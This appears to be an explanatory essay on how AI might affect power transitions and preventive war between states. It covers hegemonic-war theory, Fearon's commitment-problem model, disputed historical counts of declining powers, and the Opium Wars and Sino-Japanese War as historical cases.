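# Hegemony, Declining Powers and the Spread of AI Between States

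## Hegemony, decline and why a shift of power can lead to war

Scholars since Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, have traced some of the most destructive wars to periods when one state was gaining on another. New technology has often contributed to these shifts in power. Warships, railways and nuclear weapons each strengthened some states against others, and artificial intelligence (AI) may do the same. This raises the questions of whether AI becomes more dangerous when the leading states fear that a rival will overtake them, and whether it becomes more dangerous as it spreads from the states that have it first to the rest.

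A government that fears decline may take risks it would otherwise refuse, such as rushing an unsafe AI system into use or going to war while it can still win. The effect of AI spreading to more states is harder to predict, because it gives more of them a dangerous capability but also makes it more difficult for any one state to dominate the others. To analyze either effect, we first need to define some terms and then explain why a change in relative strength would lead to war when war harms nearly everyone who fights.

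### Power, hegemony and the spread of technology

In this literature, power is a state's ability to get its way with other states, by force if necessary. Scholars can't measure it directly, so they use proxies. The simplest is total output, the value of everything a country produces in a year. This overstates the power of large, poor countries, where most output goes to keeping people alive. Some scholars therefore subtract upkeep (the cost of feeding, policing and protecting the population) and count only what remains for the state to use abroad. Others use military indices. Researchers often combine the military, economic and demographic indicators from the Correlates of War Project, an academic data collection, into a single number. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy warns that these indicators miss sudden jumps in strength, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian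 railway in 1904 or Iraq's nuclear programme. They could also miss a jump in AI capability.

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce most of the rules by which other states deal with one another. Polarity is the number of great powers in the system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. *Understanding change in times of crises* (Kai He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States as a hegemon whose relative decline "appears inevitable", and China as the leading candidate to end the unipolar order. This is a forecast, and many people have announced American decline before.

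Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of power compared with its rivals. A state can be in relative decline while its economy grows. If its economy grows by 2% a year and its rival's by 6%, it gets richer every year but still declines relative to that rival. Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that such a state may still have a reason to attack, and that its leaders act on their perception of the trend, which can be wrong. A power transition is the period in which the rising state approaches and passes the leading one.

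Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the state that has it first to other states, while adoption is the spread of its use through one country's economy or armed forces. If a ministry downloads a foreign AI model but its officials keep working as before, the technology has diffused but has hardly been adopted. The means of building advanced AI are now concentrated in the United States and China, which employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90% of its computing power, according to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026). It is disputed how long a leading state can keep its advantage in AI. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026) contrasts those who expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly with those who expect catching up to become slower and costlier.

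### Three theories of who attacks

According to balance-of-power theory, the oldest answer in the field, roughly equal strength keeps the peace, and a state that pulls ahead attacks its weaker neighbours. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) instead argued for power transition theory, in which peace is most secure when one state is far ahead and war becomes likely as a challenger catches up.

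Organski and Kugler picture the world as a pyramid. A dominant state is at the top, with the great powers just below it. The dominant state and its supporters set up the existing order and take most of the benefit. A country that grows strong late finds that others have already shared out the advantages, and that the dominant state will give up only a small part of them. Near-equality in power therefore leads to war only if the challenger is also dissatisfied. Organski and Kugler expect the challenger to start the war while it is still the weaker side.

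Organski and Kugler also locate the source of power inside countries. Balance-of-power theorists treat a state's own resources as more or less fixed, so that it can gain strength quickly only by making alliances or breaking those of its rivals. Organski and Kugler attribute the large differences in power to population, economic productivity and how well a government can draw on its people and wealth for national purposes. AI bears most directly on this part of their theory.

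Robert Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, based his explanation on Thucydides' account of Athens and Sparta. It begins with a stable hierarchy under one hegemon. A subordinate state then grows faster than the rest and comes into conflict with the hegemon. The other states side with one or the other, forming two blocs that each see the other's gain as their own loss. A small incident can then set off a general war, and the outcome decides who will lead the next order. In Thucydides' account, Athens grew through trade, finance and above all naval power, while Sparta, a conservative land power whose economy depended on slavery, fell behind.

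Gilpin does not specify which side must strike first. In his main case, the declining hegemon issued an ultimatum that led Athens to declare war. He calls the structure a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war, and thinks most wars arise instead from distrust and escalating crises.

The theory of preventive war centres on the declining state. Levy defines prevention as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power, on the logic of "better now than later". Pre-emption, by contrast, is a response to an attack that seems imminent. Levy classes Israel's bombing of Egyptian airfields in 1967 as pre-emptive and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as preventive, because nobody expected an Iraqi nuclear attack that year.

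Levy argues that the preventive motive should be stronger when the coming loss of power is large, fast and apparently permanent, and when the rival is about to cross a threshold, most clearly by acquiring nuclear weapons. It should also be stronger when the declining state has a good chance of winning now with bearable losses, and sees no ally or economic recovery that would protect it later. Levy takes a further condition from the political scientist Dale Copeland's work on shifting power, which is that the motive is stronger in a bipolar system. A declining state there is less likely to find future allies, and because the two leading states are far stronger than all others, it can weaken itself in a war without becoming vulnerable to a third state. That condition would hold if AI leaves the United States and China far ahead of the rest.

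Levy writes that he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause. The motive is also often absent where the theory might predict it. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

Which of these theories is closer to the truth affects what states should do. If challengers start the wars, a leading state has reason to stay far ahead or to give the challenger a better deal. If declining states start them, the danger comes from the leader's fears, so a rising state has reason to reassure it.

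### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out a gap in arguments of this kind. War destroys lives and wealth, so if both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide whatever is in dispute along those lines and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Explaining why war looked attractive doesn't explain why the two sides failed to agree on such a deal. Fearon gave two main answers.

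Private information is one reason a shift of power can lead to war. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, the Russians badly underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this by announcing how good its forces were, since the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a secret AI capability might face the same problem.

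Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but no authority above states can hold it to that promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its odds are good.

In a simple example, two states dispute a prize, such as a trade route, that yields a benefit of 1 every year forever. Each values a benefit next year at d = 0.9 of the same benefit this year, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1−d) = 10 today. The winner of a war takes the whole stream. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 = 0.6, and a war in any later year with probability p2. War immediately reduces the declining state's payoff by C = 1.

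War now is therefore worth p1/(1−d) − C = 6 − 1 = 5 to the decliner.

Peace is worth whatever the decliner gets this year plus whatever the rising state will leave it afterwards. To avoid an attack this year, the most the rising state can do is hand over the entire yield, which is 1. Next year it is stronger, and it will raise its demands until the decliner is only just willing to accept them. At that point the decliner gets no more than a later war would bring it, which is p2/(1−d) − C, or nothing if that figure is negative. Peace is worth at most

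1 + d × max(0, p2/(1−d) − C).

| Cost of war, C | Later chance of winning, p2 | War now | Peace, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (no decline) | 5 | 5.50 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 | War |
| 1 | 0.30 | 5 | 2.80 | War |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | Peace |

With C = 1, the declining state is better off going to war when p2 falls below about 0.54. Fearon writes the same condition using the rising state's odds, q1 now and q2 later. In his version, the declining state is better off going to war if d × q2 − q1 is greater than C(1−d)².

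This is a commitment problem because a better deal exists. Suppose p2 is 0.3 and the two states agree to split the yield 60 to 40 for ever. The decliner gets 6 in present value, where war would bring it 5. The rising state gets 4, where fighting now would bring it 3 if war costs it 1 as well. Both therefore gain from the agreement. But next year a war would be worth only 2 to the decliner, so the rising state could demand 80% of the yield and get it. This gives the rising state a reason to break the agreement, and both sides can see that before they sign.

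In Fearon's example, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, in which it loses the prize one demand at a time to a rival that doesn't need to fight. The example doesn't require the rising state to be aggressive or the declining state to expect an attack.

Robert Powell (2006) generalised the result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He showed that preventive war, war over first-strike advantages and war over territory that itself confers strength share a structure, in which bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus that peace saves. Fearon assumes that the rising state takes the whole saving from peace once it is strong, whereas Powell considers the most it could credibly leave to the other side. If war reduces each state's payoff by 1 in the example above, Powell's assumption lowers the threshold for war from 0.54 to about 0.34.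 The threshold therefore depends on which state has more bargaining power, but a large enough shift in power leads to war in both versions.

The risk of war depends on the speed of a state's decline as much as on its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over six years, by five percentage points a year, with everything else as in the table, war is not worthwhile for it in any year, because the rising state can make up for each year's loss out of the current yield. The same fall in a single year leads to war. A slow decline lets the two sides adjust the terms as they go.

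When a new capability spreads from the leader to its rival, the leader's future odds get worse, and they get worse quickly if the rival acquires it quickly. But a state that has fallen behind has less to fear from waiting if it expects to copy its rival's advance within months. Fearon notes that a rising state can even gain by giving away some of its new strength, since that may spare it an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed others to gain some too.

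The last row of the table shows the case where war is very costly. War now is worth 6 − C, while peace is always worth at least this year's yield of 1. If C is above 5, half the value of the entire prize, peace is therefore better at any p2, even 0.3. Nuclear weapons plausibly put the cost far above that. He and colleagues base much of their hope for a peaceful transition between the United States and China on mutually assured destruction, the ability of each side to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

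Organski and Kugler, however, concluded from their own tests that nuclear arsenals make less difference than people assume, and that states in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicts, though they were writing about the first decades of the nuclear age. C is also large only in a war where the other side can and will retaliate. Israel's strikes in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007 were limited attacks on programmes that had not yet produced a weapon. A large C may deter all-out war but leave room for limited attacks that seem to carry little risk, which is why the argument returns in proposals to attack or sabotage a rival's AI projects.

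The model also fits some of the history poorly. It implies that a rising state should never attack, since its position improves every year it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak and rising states have gone to war, and name Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Japan may not be a clear counterexample, since Copeland, in an essay that Levy cites, treats its 1941 attack as a desperate preventive war by a state that expected to run short of resources. Whether a state counts as rising or declining can depend on the rival it is compared with and the measure of power used.

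Real leaders can only guess at p2, and their guesses about the cost of war may be no better. Bismarck thought preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". But Levy cites psychological evidence that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make declining states more willing to gamble than the arithmetic suggests.

### The inputs to power that AI could change

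AI would set off this mechanism only if it changed the expected balance of power greatly and quickly. *The War Ledger* suggests how it could, by tracing power to demographic, economic and political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that AI matters to the rivalry between the United States and China because it acts on these sources of power. Analysts miss this when they treat AI as just another weapon or as a matter for one industry. The argument is conceptual, so it indicates the direction of AI's effect but doesn't estimate its size.

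AI could change labour more than any other input to national power. Population normally shifts more slowly than any other source of power, while political capacity is the most volatile, according to a University of Hawaii summary of power transition theory. No government can double its workforce in five years, but if AI systems can do the work of people, a country's effective workforce grows as fast as it can add chips and electricity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues in *National Power After AI* that replacing human cognitive labour with machines may eventually matter on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It adds that industrialisation came in waves over decades. If AI follows that precedent, the shift in power would be very large but slow enough for states to bargain over.

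Research is different because it affects the rate of growth as well as the level. A state whose AI speeds up science, including the science of building better AI, may widen its lead each year, and its rivals would then have to expect a steeper decline than they would from today's gap alone. Much of this research happens outside government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts American federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different years and kinds of spending, but private investment is still about thirty times larger. In Organski and Kugler's terms, American power then depends partly on political capacity, meaning how far the government can draw on what a few companies own.

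The gap between diffusion and adoption matters most in military capability. CSET's example is the German Blitzkrieg, which came from a new way of organising motor vehicles and radios. An army that has to retrain its officers and rewrite its doctrine before AI helps it much will gain strength gradually, in something like the five-point steps above. A capability that works on the day it arrives, such as a system that can break into an enemy's networks unaided, could shift the odds immediately. In the extreme case, it would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. He and colleagues think no single power is likely to monopolise a foolproof offensive capability in the near term, because advanced technologies spread too fast.

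## How often declining great powers have gone to war

Theories of preventive war and power transition explain why a shift of power can end in war, but not how often it does. Researchers' counts vary widely, with one project finding war in three quarters of its cases and another in fewer than a quarter. Much of the gap exists because the two projects counted different countries doing different things.

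### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The best-known count comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard who popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger created when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from his research project, lists 16 such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war. The Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. Allison's team set no numerical test for "rising" or "ruling". It took its cases from standard histories and tried to include every such rivalry since 1500.

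Declining powers did not start all 12 of these wars. In the 1520s Francis I of France, then the ruling power in western Europe, pushed his allies to invade the lands of the rising Habsburgs. But in 1630 Sweden, the rising power, invaded Habsburg Germany. China-US Focus defends Allison by arguing that his phrase covers the general danger of a power transition, whichever side attacks. That is a fair reading, but it means we can't tell from his count which side is more dangerous.

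Power transition theorists have not settled when war is most likely either. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Jack Levy points out that Organski first expected the challenger to attack before catching up, then found with Kugler that it attacked afterwards. By 2000, researchers in the same school again thought war was more likely before the challenger overtook the leading power.

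Allison's critics object most to his choice of cases. MacDougall's 2017 review of Allison's book, also titled *Destined for War*, found that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases from 2012 to 2014, and 12 in 16 from 2015. Allison later swapped one peaceful case for another. His project also named 14 other candidates, half of which had ended in war.

Hanania (2021) noted in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* that adding all of those candidates would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63% instead of 75%. The result would then miss the 5% limit that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance. If war and peace were equally likely in every case, 12 or more wars in 16 would come up by chance about 4% of the time, but 19 or more in 30 would come up about 10% of the time. Of the seven cases since 1950, only one led to war. Nuclear weapons may explain this, but Hanania lists other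 possible reasons, including greater wealth and better intelligence about rivals' strength.

Hanania also argues that Allison selected pairs of states that were already antagonists, which would inflate the share of cases that ended in war. Allison's list omits the United States taking over France's role in Indochina, which neither state treated as a challenge. But it includes Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s, although Germany, Britain and France are allies.

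Allison has replied that he meant to explore a phenomenon, not to create a dataset for statisticians. But he also wrote in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China "is more likely than not". That is a statistical claim, and 16 hand-picked cases are too few to support it.

The outcome measure is also crude. As MacDougall notes, "no war" covers both Britain's accommodation of the United States around 1900 and the Cold War. Imitating these two cases would require nearly opposite policies. Researchers at New York University who replicated the project proposed measuring the quality of relations between the two states instead.

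### MacDonald and Parent's declining states

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent started with declining states, which they identified numerically. They counted a great power as being in acute relative decline if it lost a place in the ranking by share of world output for at least five years. They found 18 cases since 1870.

Most of these states retrenched, meaning they cut commitments and spending to fit their means. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the two authors' summary of their results, puts the number at 11 to 15 of the 18. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases. Over five years, military spending rose by 2.2% in the average declining state and by 8.4% in other great powers. Declining states were also 26% less likely to start a dispute with another state. In the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens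 when great powers decline*, Parent concludes that decline is "one of the biggest causes of peace".

MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched and avoided disputes. This seems to conflict with Fearon's model of the commitment problem, in which faster decline is more dangerous. The two can be reconciled, because in the model a state attacks to prevent a loss it expects, whereas MacDonald and Parent measured output that a state had already lost, when it was too late for an attack to prevent the loss.

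The evidence for their claim that retrenchment works is weaker. Six of the 15 retrenching states regained their former rank, and none of the states that did not retrench did. But if 15 of the 18 states retrenched, only three are left for comparison. Even if each of those three had the same 40% chance of recovery, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them recovered.

Kyle Haynes and William Thompson published replies in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). *Decline or Renewal?* (Zelikow, 2019) reports that one of the replies objected to using output as the sole measure of decline. MacDonald and Parent answered that output is objective and that the alternatives don't work across different countries and periods.

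Their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, uses the same measure with a revised set of 16 cases. Zelikow, a historian who has also worked in five American administrations, points out that the new set shows no decline for the United States or China. It therefore misses the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions of Chinese starved, and the Cultural Revolution that followed. During the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India, but after the worst of the Cultural Revolution it sought better relations with the United States. The measure also misses Germany's fear of Russia in 1914.

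Zelikow would instead look for periods when a country's leaders debated their own decline. He thinks the cases would still support the book's main argument even if this tripled their number, because he too sees retrenchment as a common and often sensible response.

Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) is more sceptical. Britain is the declining state in 6 of the 16 cases and Germany the rising state in 8, so the results may reflect British and German habits more than a general rule. The dataset also treats losing first place the same as losing a lower rank. A country that slips from third to fifth can carry on much as before, but a hegemon that slips to second may lose its ability to set the rules. The United States would be losing first place, which has few precedents.

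### How rising states treat declining ones

A declining state has less reason to fight if it expects its rival to leave it alone later. In their 2018 book, MacDonald and Parent found that rising states seldom attacked declining ones. But a rising state can also harm a declining one without attacking it. In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson asked when rising states try to weaken declining ones further and when they support them.

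According to Larson's summary in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, Shifrinson argues that how a rising state treats a declining one depends on whether the declining state would be a useful ally against someone else and on how strong its military is. If there are several great powers, the declining state may be a useful ally, so the rising state has reason to support it. If there are only two, the rising state gains by weakening its one rival. A rising state will try to drive a poorly defended rival out of the ranks of the great powers, a strategy Shifrinson calls relegation, but will weaken a well-armed one slowly to avoid provoking a war.

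Shifrinson tested this on Britain's decline after 1945 and on the end of the Soviet Union. He argues that Stalin supported Britain until 1947 as a possible partner against the United States. Larson doubts this, because Soviet diplomats were then seeking a base on the Turkish Straits and control of a former Italian colony, both at Britain's expense. She adds that a rising state's motives are often unclear even in hindsight. A declining state has to judge those motives as events unfold, so its leaders may assume the worst.

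If Shifrinson is right, the weaker state in a world with only two leading AI powers would have good reason to fear the future. Its nuclear weapons would offer some protection, but more against a sudden attempt to weaken it than against a gradual one.

### Beckley's peaking powers

Some scholars think the greatest danger comes from states that have only just stopped rising quickly. An early version of this idea appeared in The American Interest (2018), which suggested that a country may become dangerous when it peaks before achieving its ambitions. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) developed the idea through a study of the past 150 years. Beckley argues that a peaking power has both the means to act and a reason to hurry, whereas a rising power can wait and a declining one often lacks the means to fight.

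Beckley's earlier paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, identifies nearly a dozen great powers whose economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. In his account, most of them cracked down on dissent at home and expanded abroad, and none quietly accepted slower growth.

Beckley counts very different actions as expansion. Russia occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria around 1900, and Germany and Japan went to war to seize territory and resources after the economic crises of the interwar years. But France in the 1970s also counts, for sending troops to its former African colonies, as does Japan in the same decade, for buying foreign companies and patrolling sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. Such a broad definition makes it easier to find expansion in every case. Great powers often expand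 in good times too, so Beckley would also need to show that fast-growing powers that did not slow down expanded less.

His account of which peaking powers turn violent is more useful. He argues that they do so when foreign markets are closing and the state owns or controls much of the economy. Governments with close ties to large firms tend to protect them and find them new markets by force. All five countries that met both conditions used military coercion or conquest: Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Japan in the 1970s could still sell to an open world economy, and expanded mainly through trade and investment. But three of the five are Russia under different regimes, so the pattern may owe something to Russia's own history.

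Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* objects to the history in *Danger Zone*, Beckley's book with Hal Brands. The book's main analogies are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, which it presents as stalled powers that gambled on war. Historians and political scientists have many explanations for those wars, and several have little to do with fear of decline. If one of these is correct, the analogy with China is much weaker.

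### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Which states | Period | Cases | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison | A ruling power and the rival that threatens to displace it | Since about 1500 | 16 | War, started by either side | 12 |
| MacDonald and Parent | Great powers that lost a place in output for five years | Since 1870 | 18 | War close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 |
| Beckley | Fast growers whose growth fell by half | Past 150 years | Nearly a dozen | Expansion of any kind | All |

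A country can fall into different categories at once. Suppose its growth drops from 7% a year to 3.5% while its rival grows at 2%. It has peaked by Beckley's test, but it isn't declining by MacDonald and Parent's, since its share of world output may still be growing. Allison could count it as the rising power that threatens the leader.

The studies also cover different lengths of time. Allison's rivalries can last for generations, and his case of the Habsburgs and the Ottomans includes wars from 1526 to 1699. MacDonald and Parent looked only at the years around a change in rank. Suppose the chance of war is 15% in any five-year period, which is within the range they found. If that risk stayed the same for forty years, the chance of at least one war would be about 73%, close to Allison's figure. The risk in real rivalries surely rises and falls, but a low risk of war over a few years is compatible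 with a high risk over decades.

More data won't easily settle the matter, because there have been few great powers and the same ones keep reappearing. Three of the 12 wars on Allison's list involve the Habsburgs, first as the rising power against France and then as the ruling power against the Ottomans and Sweden. In the DiCicco and colleagues roundtable, Levy concludes that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, though it may still make war much more likely.

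All three counts could also miss preventive wars, because they start from changes that historians or economists can see in the record, while governments launch such wars over declines they only forecast. A state that attacks to prevent its decline may never show up in the data as having declined. This limitation is serious for AI, because leaders could expect a large loss of power years before it affects national output.

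### Which powers are declining now

Whether the United States is in decline depends on the measure. It still has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates, but China's is larger when adjusted for what money buys in each country. In 2011 MacDonald and Parent described the United States as having a declining share of power and advised it to retrench, yet their 2018 dataset shows no American decline because the country had not lost its rank.

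Beckley treats China as a clear case of a peaking power. By his figures, its growth fell from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and he cites economists who think the true 2019 rate was about half that. At 6% China was still gaining quickly on the United States, but at 3% it was barely gaining. Comparing 2007 with 2019 exaggerates the fall, because one was a boom year and the other a slow one, whereas Beckley's test compares average growth over two decades. The longer-term pressures are easier to establish. He expects China to lose 200 million workers and gain 200 million people of retirement age over about thirty years.

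In an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, Beckley argued that fast-rising great powers have disappeared. He put China's debt at more than 300% of its annual output and pointed to its dependence on imported oil and foreign customers. The United States also has heavy debt and slow productivity growth, but he thinks its geography, resources and ability to attract immigrants leave it better placed. He sees its main weakness as its difficulty in turning these advantages into usable power.

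Russia is the clearest example of a weakened power using force. Its economy grew by about 8% a year in the 2000s, according to Beckley's *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), then stalled when commodity prices fell after the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that Moscow responded by pressing its neighbours into a customs union, and that this led to the crisis in Ukraine and the annexation of Crimea in 2014. His explanation gives the economy a larger role than many others do. Still, weakness alone does not guarantee restraint, since Russia has fought a major war despite being far weaker than the Soviet Union was.

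Allison's and Beckley's theories lead to opposite forecasts for a slowing China. Tufts University notes that if China falls behind economically, the war Allison fears can't start the way he predicts, but the danger Beckley describes increases. American policy that slows China's growth could therefore reduce one risk and raise the other.

### AI as a remedy for decline

A government facing decline may look to technology to restore growth. Under its "dual circulation" policy, China relies more on its home market and spends heavily on innovation, and AI is one of the industries it hopes to lead. In 2022, Beckley doubted this would work. China had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on research, but its productivity was still falling and it imported 80% of its computer chips.

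That was before AI could do much skilled work. AI now looks like a more plausible remedy than most, because it could directly address two of the problems he describes, a shrinking workforce and weak productivity. It would do less about debt or imported oil, and it would improve a country's relative position only if its rivals gained less from it.

A declining state could become more patient if its government expects AI to revive the economy, since one of Levy's conditions for a strong preventive motive is that the state sees no recovery ahead. The same expectation makes it more dangerous to cut off the state's access to AI. Beckley recommended extending American export restrictions to AI chips, but he also warned that a complete technological embargo might provoke China into war. He did not say how Chinese leaders would distinguish growing restrictions from a complete embargo.

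A declining power's successful recovery can also frighten its rivals. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its long rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy until its national income was 97% of Britain's. Zelikow describes this as retrenchment that worked. In 1912 Russia began a large military programme due for completion in 1917, and its leaders became more willing to stand firm in a crisis. Germany's leaders saw this recovery and concluded that their own position would worsen with time.

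## Qing China and Meiji Japan: two answers to foreign industrial power

In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, a small British force used better technology to defeat China, the most populous empire in the world. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, later bought foreign weapons but changed few of its institutions. Japan came under similar foreign pressure about a decade after the war and rebuilt its state. When the two countries went to war in 1894 with fleets of similar size, Japan won easily.

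China had been the world's largest economy. A South China Morning Post graphic puts its share of world output at an estimated 32% in 1820, adjusted for price differences. Angus Maddison, the economist whose work underlies most such figures, put Britain's share at about 5%. These estimates are rough at best, and *Why Maddison was Wrong* argues that the Chinese data are too fragmentary to support them. Even if they are accurate, most of China's output went to feeding nearly 400 million people, which left little for war.

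### The First Opium War

Britain bought large amounts of Chinese tea but could sell little in return, so it had to pay in silver. British merchants closed the gap by selling Indian opium in China, where it was illegal. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu made the merchants hand over about 1,400 tonnes of opium, which he destroyed. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

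The British fleet that arrived in June 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, four armed steamers and about 4,000 fighting men, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures, a university history project. By 1842 the force had grown to about 12,000. China had more than 200,000 troops, but it had to defend a long coast, while the British could choose where to land. In the last major battle, at Zhenjiang on the Yangtze River, about 7,000 British troops attacked fewer than 3,000 defenders.

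Most of the British guns were on wooden sailing ships, a type that European navies had used for centuries. Steamers made these guns more useful by towing the big ships into range against wind and tide. The best known was the Nemesis, an iron paddle steamer that needed only six feet of water, so it could go up shallow rivers. It had only two heavy guns, some smaller ones and a rocket launcher. In its first battle, at Chuanbi near Guangzhou in January 1841, it landed about 600 troops and blew up a war junk. The British took both Chinese forts there in an hour and killed an estimated 500 or more Chinese, while 38 of their own men were wounded.

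A British report of 1847 put combat deaths on the British side at 69 for the whole war. Disease killed 448 men in less than six months of 1840. The same report estimated Chinese casualties, including the wounded, at 18,000 to 20,000, though another estimate is below 8,000.

The two sides could have settled much earlier. In January 1841 their negotiators, Charles Elliot and Qishan, agreed that China would cede Hong Kong and pay six million dollars. Both governments rejected the deal and punished their negotiators. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, thought Elliot had settled for too little, and the emperor thought Qishan had given away too much. But the emperor underestimated British strength because his officials kept reporting defeats as victories. Late in 1841 he asked the governor of a neighbouring province to check their accounts. This fits Fearon's argument that wars can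 result from private information, except that the emperor's own officials were hiding the information from him.

In 1842 the British sailed up the Yangtze, seized the emperor's tax barges and cut the Grand Canal, which supplied the north with grain. With Nanjing under threat, China signed a treaty that ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and promised 21 million dollars. Under this treaty and a supplement of 1843, China also lost the power to set its own tariffs and to try British subjects in its courts.

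### Subjection without conquest

Britain annexed one island and left the dynasty in power, but it gained control over parts of Chinese trade and law. Other Western states obtained similar treaties, and the system lasted about a century. Britain did not need to occupy China because it could send another fleet, as it did with France in the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860. The case supports the idea that a gap in production can lead to political subjection without conquest.

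But factories were only part of Britain's advantage in 1840, when most of its fleet was still sailing ships. Such subjection could also end. Japan accepted similar treaties in 1858 under the threat of American warships, but regained control of its courts in 1899 and of its tariffs in 1911, by which time it was a military power itself.

The Qing also had no means of attacking Britain at home, so Britain suffered little in the war. A state that led in AI could impose terms on a nuclear-armed rival in the same way only if it could prevent retaliation or keep its demands too small to provoke any.

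### Two programmes of reform

The war had little immediate effect on most Chinese, and the court did not want to publicise its defeat. Large-scale reform began only in the 1860s, after the second defeat and during the last years of the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. Under a policy called Self-Strengthening, provincial leaders such as Li Hongzhang set up arsenals and shipyards and bought warships from Germany and Britain. The yards could do advanced work, and in 1888 the Fuzhou yard launched an armoured ship, the Pingyuan.

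These leaders mostly worked around the existing institutions instead of replacing them. Officials still qualified through examinations in the Confucian classics. China had no national conscript army, and its navy consisted of four regional fleets.

Some Japanese, including the reformer Sakuma Shozan, had drawn lessons from China's defeat in the 1840s. Sakuma summed up his plan as "Eastern morality, Western technology". Chinese reformers had almost the same formula, so the two countries differed more in what they did than in their stated aims. In 1868, rebels overthrew Japan's military government in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new rulers abolished the feudal domains, created a national land tax, introduced conscription and made schooling compulsory. Most of the main reforms were in place by 1875.

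The Japanese government also paid to have Western technical knowledge translated into Japanese. According to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025), 84% of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for many of the new machines, so translators made up terms from Chinese characters, such as "electric message" for the telegraph. Government dictionaries then standardized the terms. Japanese translators had completed only eight Western technical books before 1860, but 608 by 1900. About three quarters of the translators active between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government.

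The share of manufactured goods in Japanese exports tripled between 1883 and 1896, to around 60%. To test whether the translated books had helped, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could gain from British technology by comparing the wording of its technical manuals with that of British patents. Exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure. This pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations, and on average it did not appear in regions without such books. Other reforms could have begun to take effect at the same time, but to explain the pattern they would have had to help the same industries.

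### The war of 1894 to 1895

China and Japan went to war in 1894 over influence in Korea. Their main fleets fought near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September.

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured ships | 3 | 5 |
| Other cruisers | 7 | 6 |
| Smaller vessels | 2 | 3 |
| Killed and wounded | 380 | 1,350 |
| Ships lost | 0 | 5 |

China had the more heavily armoured ships. Its German-built flagship, the Dingyuan, had four 12-inch guns and a 14-inch armour belt. Both Chinese battleships survived the battle, so the armour worked. But the Dingyuan dated from 1881, and China had stopped buying major warships abroad in the late 1880s, while Japan had continued. Japan's newer cruisers were faster and had quick-firing guns, which could fire several shots in the time an older gun took to fire one. The Chinese were also short of good shells, and early in the battle their flagship lost its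 ability to signal, leaving the other ships without clear orders.

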